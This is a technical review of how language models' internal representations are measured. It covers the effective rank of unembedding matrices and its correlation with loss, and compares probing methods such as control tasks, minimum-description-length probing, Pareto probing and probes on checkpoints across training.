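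The main metric was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores, as a percentage of its largest possible value. Across all 108 models, this metric had a Spearman correlation of −0.70 with loss, so models that scored higher on it generally predicted text better.

But models with nearly the same loss could have very different effective ranks. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the rank ranged from 40% to 80%. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%. The worst models were not the ones with the lowest rank, and many models with a high rank did poorly. Loss on the training distribution predicted loss on other kinds of text much better than effective rank did.

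The table shows how rank and loss responded to each setting.

| Setting increased | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models; falls in larger ones with a moderate increase |
| Learning rate | Changes little | Changes a lot, in a direction that depends on model size |
| Final learning rate, as a share of the peak | Highest at 10% | Rises |
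| Training tokens | Rises | Falls |

A higher rank does not always mean a better model. Rank and loss move in opposite directions in the row for training tokens, but in the same direction in the row for the final learning rate, so choosing the version with the higher rank there would select the one with the higher loss.

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the effect of batch size to common tokens, which dominate the updates in small batches and push the rows of the unembedding matrix in similar directions. Large batches average over more text, which keeps the rows more spread out. But beyond a certain size, a larger batch no longer improves the model.

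The result for training tokens is harder to interpret because Kulkarni and colleagues used larger batches for models with larger token budgets, to keep the number of training steps manageable. Larger batches raise the rank on their own, so the additional data may have contributed little to the increase.

A change of architecture shows the same problem. Using a single matrix both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, as some models do, raised the rank from 49% to 56% in the 4-million-parameter model and from 85% to 88% in the 75-million-parameter one. The loss worsened from 6.68 to 6.78 in the small model but improved slightly from 4.62 to 4.59 in the large one.

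Rank was more informative about how well a model performs after its weights are rounded, which developers often do to finished models to save memory. In the 4-million-parameter models, a lower rank almost always went with a higher loss after rounding. Some of these models, trained with weak weight decay, had a very low rank and performed well before rounding but badly after it. The relationship was less consistent in the largest models.

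Kulkarni and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on computer code and on mathematical web pages. Rank didn't reliably predict how well the models learned the new material or how much of their earlier ability they lost. Models trained with weak weight decay had the lowest ranks, yet they tended to perform best on the original text distribution even after fine-tuning.

### Does low rank make a model get worse?

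Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters get worse towards the end of pretraining. Earlier studies attributed this to the low rank of the models' unembedding matrices. To test this explanation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model to match Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was that the OLMo model ran attention and the MLP sequentially in each layer, while Pythia runs them in parallel.

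Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training, just as its rank dropped sharply. The matched OLMo model showed neither change. A third model, which also used the OLMo design but was trained on 8 billion tokens in small batches, ended with a substantially lower rank, but its loss didn't rise.

Low rank alone therefore doesn't make a model get worse. However, this third model is an imperfect test of late training. The paper's batch size and text length imply that it trained for about 122,000 steps, close to Pythia's 143,000, but it saw less than 3% as many tokens. Its rank also fell gradually, and a sudden drop may indicate a different problem.

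Kulkarni and colleagues also write that low rank isn't necessary for this decline. To show that, they would need a model that declines while its rank stays high, and they report none. They suspect that Pythia's parallel layers contribute to the decline, but they haven't tested this separately.

### Which metrics agree

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between the unembedding matrix's rows, and the matrix's isotropy, which compares the rows' weakest and strongest alignment with any direction. Cosine similarity mostly agreed with effective rank. Matrices with low effective rank tended to have rows pointing in similar directions, but some with high effective rank did too. Isotropy stayed near 0.5 for most models, changed mainly with weight decay, and was largely unrelated to the other two metrics.

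They also tried IsoScore, a measure of how evenly variance is spread, and it ranks two of the models in the opposite order from effective rank. The standard 28-million-parameter model uses its directions more evenly than the 4-million-parameter one by effective rank (74% compared with 49%), but less evenly by IsoScore (0.08 compared with 0.17).

Effective rank and IsoScore use the same matrix and nearly the same formula. They rank the two models in opposite orders because effective rank uses singular values, while IsoScore uses their squares, which give the strongest directions more weight. The smaller model's matrix has 64 directions. Its effective rank corresponds to about 31 equally strong directions, but by the formula in the paper, its IsoScore corresponds to only about two. For the larger model, with 384 directions, the figures are about 286 and 1.6.

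The results for the matrix don't hold for the hidden states. Kulkarni and colleagues also computed effective rank and cosine similarity for the last token's final-layer vectors. These vectors had a higher effective rank than the matrix, and it varied much less between models. It rose with stronger weight decay, hardly changed with batch size, and showed little correlation with the rank of the matrix. This makes sense because the rank of the hidden states depends on how they vary between texts, while training shapes the matrix directly through the errors in the predicted tokens.

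### Accounting for the training settings

The next table shows how the correlations with loss change after removing the effects of training choices. The fourth column shows the correlations after removing the linear effects of model size and number of tokens, and the last column shows them after accounting for all the training settings that varied.

| Metric | Measured on | Raw correlation | Without size and tokens | Without any settings |
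|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Unembedding matrix | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Cosine similarity | Unembedding matrix | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
| Isotropy | Unembedding matrix | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Effective rank | Hidden states | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Cosine similarity | Hidden states | 0.39 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

Before any adjustment, higher effective rank goes with lower loss when measured on the matrix, but with higher loss when measured on the hidden states. The hidden-state correlation is the strongest in the table, but it vanishes after adjusting for model size and training tokens, so the unadjusted result could easily be mistaken for a finding about geometry.

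The size of the remaining correlation depends on the method. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the effects of size and tokens with a standard scaling law instead of straight lines, the correlation for the matrix's effective rank was still −0.72. Another table in the paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for the adjustment that covers all settings, though both values are weak.

Accounting for settings can also hide a real effect. If stronger weight decay improved a model by raising the rank, rank would be part of the cause, but its correlation with performance would shrink once weight decay was accounted for. An experiment that changed the rank directly while keeping the settings fixed could test whether rank itself affects performance. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend such experiments and describe their own results as observational.

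Someone who already knows a model's size, training compute and number of tokens gains almost nothing from these metrics. Adding effective rank didn't improve predictions of the loss, and adding isotropy, the most useful of the five metrics, explained only about 3% more of the variance.

Effective rank may predict performance better in larger models. Within each size, the raw correlation between the matrix's effective rank and loss was between −0.61 and −0.71, so differences in size can't fully explain the correlation. After Kulkarni and colleagues accounted for the other settings, it was close to zero in the two smallest sizes, about −0.25 in the next three and −0.48 in the largest. Only the correlation in the largest size was statistically significant, and each is based on just 18 models. They suggest that their small models more often trained with batches that were too large, which kept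 the rank high while performance suffered. If so, rank could predict performance better for models trained closer to their best batch size.

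## Probing: how the classifier's complexity changes the ranking

Intrinsic dimension and effective rank describe the shape of a point cloud but don't show what information it holds, so researchers use probes to find out. If a probe for parts of speech does better on one model's hidden states than on another's, they may conclude that the first model represents parts of speech better.

That conclusion depends on the classifier. A large neural network can learn to tag parts of speech from almost any vectors that distinguish the words, so its success may be weak evidence about the language model. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that, under a weak assumption, contextual representations hold as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would then score the same on every such model.

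A linear probe is less able than a more complex one to learn the task on its own, but it may miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. Pretraining doesn't explicitly reward a model for making parts of speech linearly separable, yet linear probes work well in many settings. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that this success has mostly lacked an explanation.

### Control tasks

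Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the corpus's 45 part-of-speech tags and used it wherever that word occurred. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, every "dog" was labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

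The method assigns each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, a condition Barez and colleagues leave out when they summarise it as assigning random labels to inputs. If every occurrence got a new random label, no probe could beat chance on new text, and the control could not measure memorisation.

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers, and an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

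| Representation | Linear probe, accuracy | Linear probe, selectivity | One hidden layer, accuracy | One hidden layer, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes are more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, where they barely beat probes on the untrained network, but layer 2 has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can more easily identify the word from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and guess its usual tag.

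The ranking by selectivity can also depend on the probe. In a second task, predicting which word each word depends on, the simplest probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 than on layer 2 (6.7 compared with 6.2), while the probe with a hidden layer was more selective on layer 2 (1.4 compared with −1.0).

A smaller probe can be more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on part-of-speech tags from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, didn't reliably increase selectivity.

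*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation can't contain information about random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other experiments suggested that it was the most selective probe. A random tag depends only on the word, and the word can usually be recovered from the hidden state, so success on the control task depends partly on the representation.

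Later studies adapted the control to other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning succeeds. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the study shuffled labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs for its artificial tasks. The control probes stayed at the baseline, while the real ones scored between 94% and 100%.

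### Measuring effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In the paper's setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for some words, but only Alice knows the tags. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover every tag.

In the online code, Alice sends the tags in blocks. She sends the first block without any prediction, using $\log_2 K$ bits per tag, where $K$ is the number of possible tags. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the second block, using $-\log_2 p$ bits for a tag to which the probe gave probability $p$. Before each later block, they retrain the probe on all the blocks sent so far.

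Suppose there are sixteen words and four possible tags. The table compares two invented representations. For simplicity, we assume that the probe gives every correct tag in a block the same probability.

| Words sent | Words already used for training | Probability of correct tag, A | Bits, A | Probability of correct tag, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
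| 3–4 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 5.3 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 5.9 |
| Total | | | 8.5 | | 19.2 |

Without a probe, the tags would take 32 bits to encode. With enough additional training data, the probes for A and B might both reach 97% accuracy, and they would tie on that measure. The code for B is more than twice as long as the code for A because B's probe needs more examples to learn the pattern.

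Voita and Titov also used a variational code, whose length includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights along with the tags. Neither code's length includes the weights of the language model.

A repeat of the ELMo experiment used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 is the word vectors, before any context is added.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
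|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Code length also varied less than accuracy across random seeds. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% compared with 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% compared with 97.48%), but its code was clearly shorter than layer 2's with all five seeds.

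Selectivity and description length both address the weaknesses of accuracy, but they rank these layers in opposite orders. Selectivity favours layer 2 (7.9, against 5.6 for layer 1), while description length favours layer 1, which has the shorter code. Selectivity penalises a layer for making words easy to identify, whereas the code length for the real tags does not.

The two codes don't always agree with each other either, though Voita and Titov conclude that they do. They agree on the large differences, but in a further experiment on recognising names, the variational code was shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 (27 kilobits compared with 30), while the online code was shorter for layer 2 (26 compared with 27). When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was longer in the trained network than in one with random weights (56.8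 compared with 54.3). The online code was shorter in the trained network, as expected (55 compared with 65).

### Accuracy and complexity together

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't settle on one level of probe complexity at all. They trained many probes on each representation and looked at the best accuracy available at each level. They compared these representations:

- BERT, in a multilingual version, which gives a word a different vector in each context.
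- ALBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT, for English only.
- fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere.
- One-hot vectors, which only identify the word. In this study, the word vectors behind them were trained along with the probe.
- Random vectors, one fixed vector for each word.

The study covered Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For each combination of language, representation and labelling task, the researchers trained 100 linear probes and 50 networks with up to five hidden layers, where any network drawn with zero hidden layers was also linear. They measured complexity in three main ways.

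A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each tag. The **rank** of $W$ is the number of its non-zero singular values, and 50 of the linear probes had a limit on this rank. The **nuclear norm** is the sum of the singular values. Training for the other 50 linear probes minimised the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times this norm, with a different $\lambda$ for each probe. The two measures can order probes differently. A matrix with singular values 10, 0.1 and 0.1 has a rank of 3 and a nuclear norm of 10.2, while one with values 6 and 6 has a lower rank, 2, but a higher norm, 12.

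The third measure is **memorisation**. Pimentel and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training data, retrained each of the 50 networks on them, and recorded its training accuracy. A network that can fit more of the shuffled labels counts as more complex. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they used training accuracy and shuffled labels across individual occurrences of words, so "dog" could have different labels in different places. In a variant, they also shuffled the words of each text.

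A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes for a representation form its Pareto frontier, and the area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises it as one number. Suppose representation A allows 60% accuracy from a complexity of 0.1 and 90% from 0.5, while B allows 80% from 0.1 and never improves. Up to a complexity of 1, the areas are

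$$A: 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.69, \qquad B: 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72.$$

B has the larger area, although the best probe on A is more accurate. If we extend the range to a complexity of 2 and divide each area by the range's width, A has 0.80 and B has 0.76, so the order reverses. The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues had to set one and chose 400 for the labelling tasks. They recommend always showing the frontier alongside the hypervolume.

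### BERT against fastText

On part-of-speech labelling with the nuclear norm, either fastText or one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. One-hot vectors can't have beaten it at every level alone, because their hypervolume is slightly below BERT's in all three languages. One-hot vectors did best with the simplest probes, since a word's identity is usually enough to predict its part of speech. Choosing each word's most common tag in the training data, without using any vectors, was 83 to 87% accurate in four of the languages and 72% accurate in Marathi.

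The next table shows hypervolumes for BERT and fastText on this task, with BERT first in each pair.

| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.70 |
| English | 0.91, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.67, 0.69 |

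In Basque and Finnish, fastText leads when complexity is measured by nuclear norm, but BERT leads when it is measured by rank. In Marathi, BERT leads on both measures, but fastText leads on memorisation. English and Turkish are the only languages where the same model leads on every measure.

Vector length may explain some of this. If we double the length of every vector in a representation, a probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large, so its nuclear norm halves while its rank stays the same. Unless researchers first bring the vectors to a common scale, the nuclear norm favours representations with long vectors.

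Nuclear norm and memorisation rank one-hot and random vectors in opposite orders in Basque, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. In Basque, one-hot vectors have a hypervolume of 0.84 and random vectors 0.58 when complexity is measured by nuclear norm, but 0.57 and 0.63 when it is measured by memorisation. This is probably because training the one-hot vectors along with the probe gives the probe more room to memorise shuffled labels, so it counts as more complex.

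Pimentel and colleagues concluded that labelling single words is too easy a test, so they turned to dependency parsing, in which the probe must work out the grammatical tree of a whole sentence. They removed the part of their parser that processes context, so it had to rely on whatever context the vectors contained. With complexity measured by memorisation, the English hypervolumes were 0.57 for BERT and ALBERT, 0.54 for RoBERTa, 0.40 for fastText, 0.39 for random vectors and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also beat fastText in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

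The advantage also depends on how simple the probe has to be. When Pimentel and colleagues used linear probes for parsing and kept the nuclear norm very low, one-hot vectors again gave the best results.

### What a complexity measure describes

Pimentel and colleagues draw two distinctions that apply to complexity measures in general. The first is between measures of a model family, meaning all the functions that an architecture with given settings could compute, and measures of a learned model with one particular set of weights. The second is between capacity and bias. Capacity determines which functions are possible, and bias makes training more likely to arrive at some of them than others.

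A limit on rank reduces the capacity of the probe family, because training cannot produce a matrix of higher rank. A penalty on the nuclear norm leaves the capacity unchanged but biases training towards small singular values. Training on shuffled labels estimates the capacity of a family under particular settings. The intrinsic dimension of BERT's hidden states describes a learned model on a sample of text. Two of these measures can rank the same models differently without either being wrong, because one may describe what a family can fit and the other what a model has learned.

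### Where the claim about rankings comes from

Chen and colleagues state that complexity metrics "can provide radically different rankings between models" and cite *Pareto Probing*, which shares an author, Naomi Saphra, with their paper. *Pareto Probing* supports only part of this claim.

The ranking shows how well simple and complex probes do on each representation, so the complexity is that of the probes, not of the language models. Three of the six representations (fastText, one-hot and random vectors) don't come from contextual language models.

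In most cases, the rankings don't differ radically. Pimentel and colleagues moved most of their rank results to an appendix because the trend was similar to that for the nuclear norm. For English part-of-speech labelling, the published hypervolumes put the six representations in nearly the same order by all three measures, with Spearman correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. In Basque, the nuclear norm and memorisation disagree about first and second place and about third and fourth, but their correlation is still 0.6.

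The ranking can change a great deal with the level of probe complexity a researcher allows. One-hot vectors do best with very simple probes, and contextual models usually do best on parsing with more complex ones. *Pareto Probing* also argues that the choice of complexity measure affects how much linguistic structure a researcher will find. Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, and their own measurements on BERT, where intrinsic dimension and weight norm moved in opposite directions for most of training, are better evidence for it than *Pareto Probing* is.

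### Probes at successive checkpoints

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints. Their linear probes for grammatical properties made 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of training. The researchers also tested the model's own predictions, without a trained classifier, by having it fill in blanks and compare sentences. On most tests of factual and common-sense knowledge, the model took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score, and it never developed many reasoning abilities. On one test, choosing between words such as "always" and "never", it did best before any training. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) also reports that RoBERTa's probes for syntax levelled off early, while probes for meaning were still improving.

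*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein et al., 2023) compares F1 scores with description length, using linear probes for nine tasks on 58 BERT checkpoints from each of five random seeds. F1 scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the score for parts of speech then levelled off. But the description length for parts of speech kept falling, so the information was still becoming easier to extract. The score for question answering stayed near the 50% expected from guessing throughout, although its description length also fell. A researcher using F1 would date the end of learning much earlier than one using description length.

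The probe for grammatical dependencies also showed the steep rise. In similar BERT runs by Chen and colleagues, attention heads began to specialise in these relations only at around step 20,000. Linear probes may therefore detect syntax before attention heads specialise in it, but the comparison is loose because the training data and test texts differed.

Even the untrained BERT reached an F1 score above 60% on tagging parts of speech and on recognising phrases that refer to the same thing. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues think the probes memorised the random but fixed vectors of individual words. They reported each later code length relative to that of the untrained models.

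Probe accuracy can depend as much on the protocol as on the checkpoint. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models lists of six invented pairs, each linking a name to a task, and then asked for the task linked to one name. Guessing among the six tasks would give 17% accuracy. For the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, a probe on the last layer was right about 38% of the time and one on the best layer about 70%. A separate implementation, with its own trials and choice of layer, reached 97%.

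A probe can also become outdated. While another model, Olmo-3-7B, was being trained to write code with reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a probe trained on the starting checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the frozen probe's decline therefore reflects a mismatch between the probe and the new hidden states. In BERT, the directions that probes used kept turning by 5 to 20 degrees between checkpoints even at the end of training. Researchers studying learning should retrain their probes at every checkpoint, although a frozen probe is useful for testing whether a monitoring tool still works after a model update.

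### New information or easier access

A rising probe score could mean that the hidden states have gained information or that existing information has become easier to extract. For properties that the text determines, such as a word's part of speech in a given sentence, the second explanation is usually right. An untrained network with random weights normally maps different texts to different vectors, so an ideal probe could recover the text and compute the property from it. Training can't add to the information in the text, so it only changes how much data and how complex a probe are needed to extract the property.

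The same reasoning applies across layers. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to test whether Pythia-6.9B's activations show that the preceding text is true or false, and found that the signal emerged gradually over many layers. Each layer computes its vectors entirely from earlier ones, so the vectors at all positions together can't gain information from one layer to the next, though a single position can receive it from others.

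Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* how much information a random network can preserve. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a large artificial vector to its internal activations for one of them. They then used a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from a later layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. Before the model was trained, the probe's accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a probe with shuffled labels. After 8.4 billion training tokens, its accuracy was 98.3%.

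In practice, the distinction between adding information and exposing it isn't sharp. An untrained attention head mixes all earlier positions together, so the last token's vector may contain only a faint trace of a distant word. Rounding or a little noise can make that trace unrecoverable. If training strengthens it, we could reasonably say that information has arrived at that position, although it was in the prompt all along. For example, no model could have learned Ravulapalli and Chadha's invented pairs in pretraining, so the better probe scores at later checkpoints can't come from stored facts about the pairs.

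Training a language model adds knowledge that isn't in the text, such as which names belong to companies. Researchers can detect this knowledge by testing the probe on names that weren't in the probe's training data, so that it can't have memorised the answers. In *Subspace Chronicles*, scores for people and organisations kept rising after those for times and numbers had levelled off. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute this to the model encountering more names, though their test doesn't separate names the probe had seen from new ones.

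A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information. Rubin and colleagues asked OLMo 3 which sentence had changed. After 8.4 billion tokens, its answers were still at chance (11.1%), though the probe was nearly perfect. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time and the probe was right 99.1% of the time, so the probe score barely changed while the model learned to answer. The researchers chose this setting after trying many, and the gap was very different in others. When they altered the activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model answered correctly only 37.7% of the time.

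A probe on the hidden state can recover the correct answer when the model gets it wrong, even if no information about the answer is lost before the model's final choice. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, and let the hidden state equal $Z$. Suppose the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z - 2$. It always chooses 0, because the second score is either −2 or −1. A probe on the hidden state is right every time the model is wrong, but so is a probe on the scores, since $Z$ can be computed from the second score. Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared the two kinds of probe on the late errors of Pythia-1.4B and found no detectable advantage for the hidden state.

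Changing the hidden state gives more direct evidence. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed it from the model's wrong answer towards the correct one, along a direction taken from the probe. In Pythia-1.4B, this corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end of training. A push of the same size in a random direction corrected 5, 12 and 21 errors at the same steps. So by step 8,000 the later layers already responded to the direction the probe found. When the probe had to choose the target answer, the push corrected 3, 56 and 174 errors. These results show that the model can respond to such a direction, but not that it relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.
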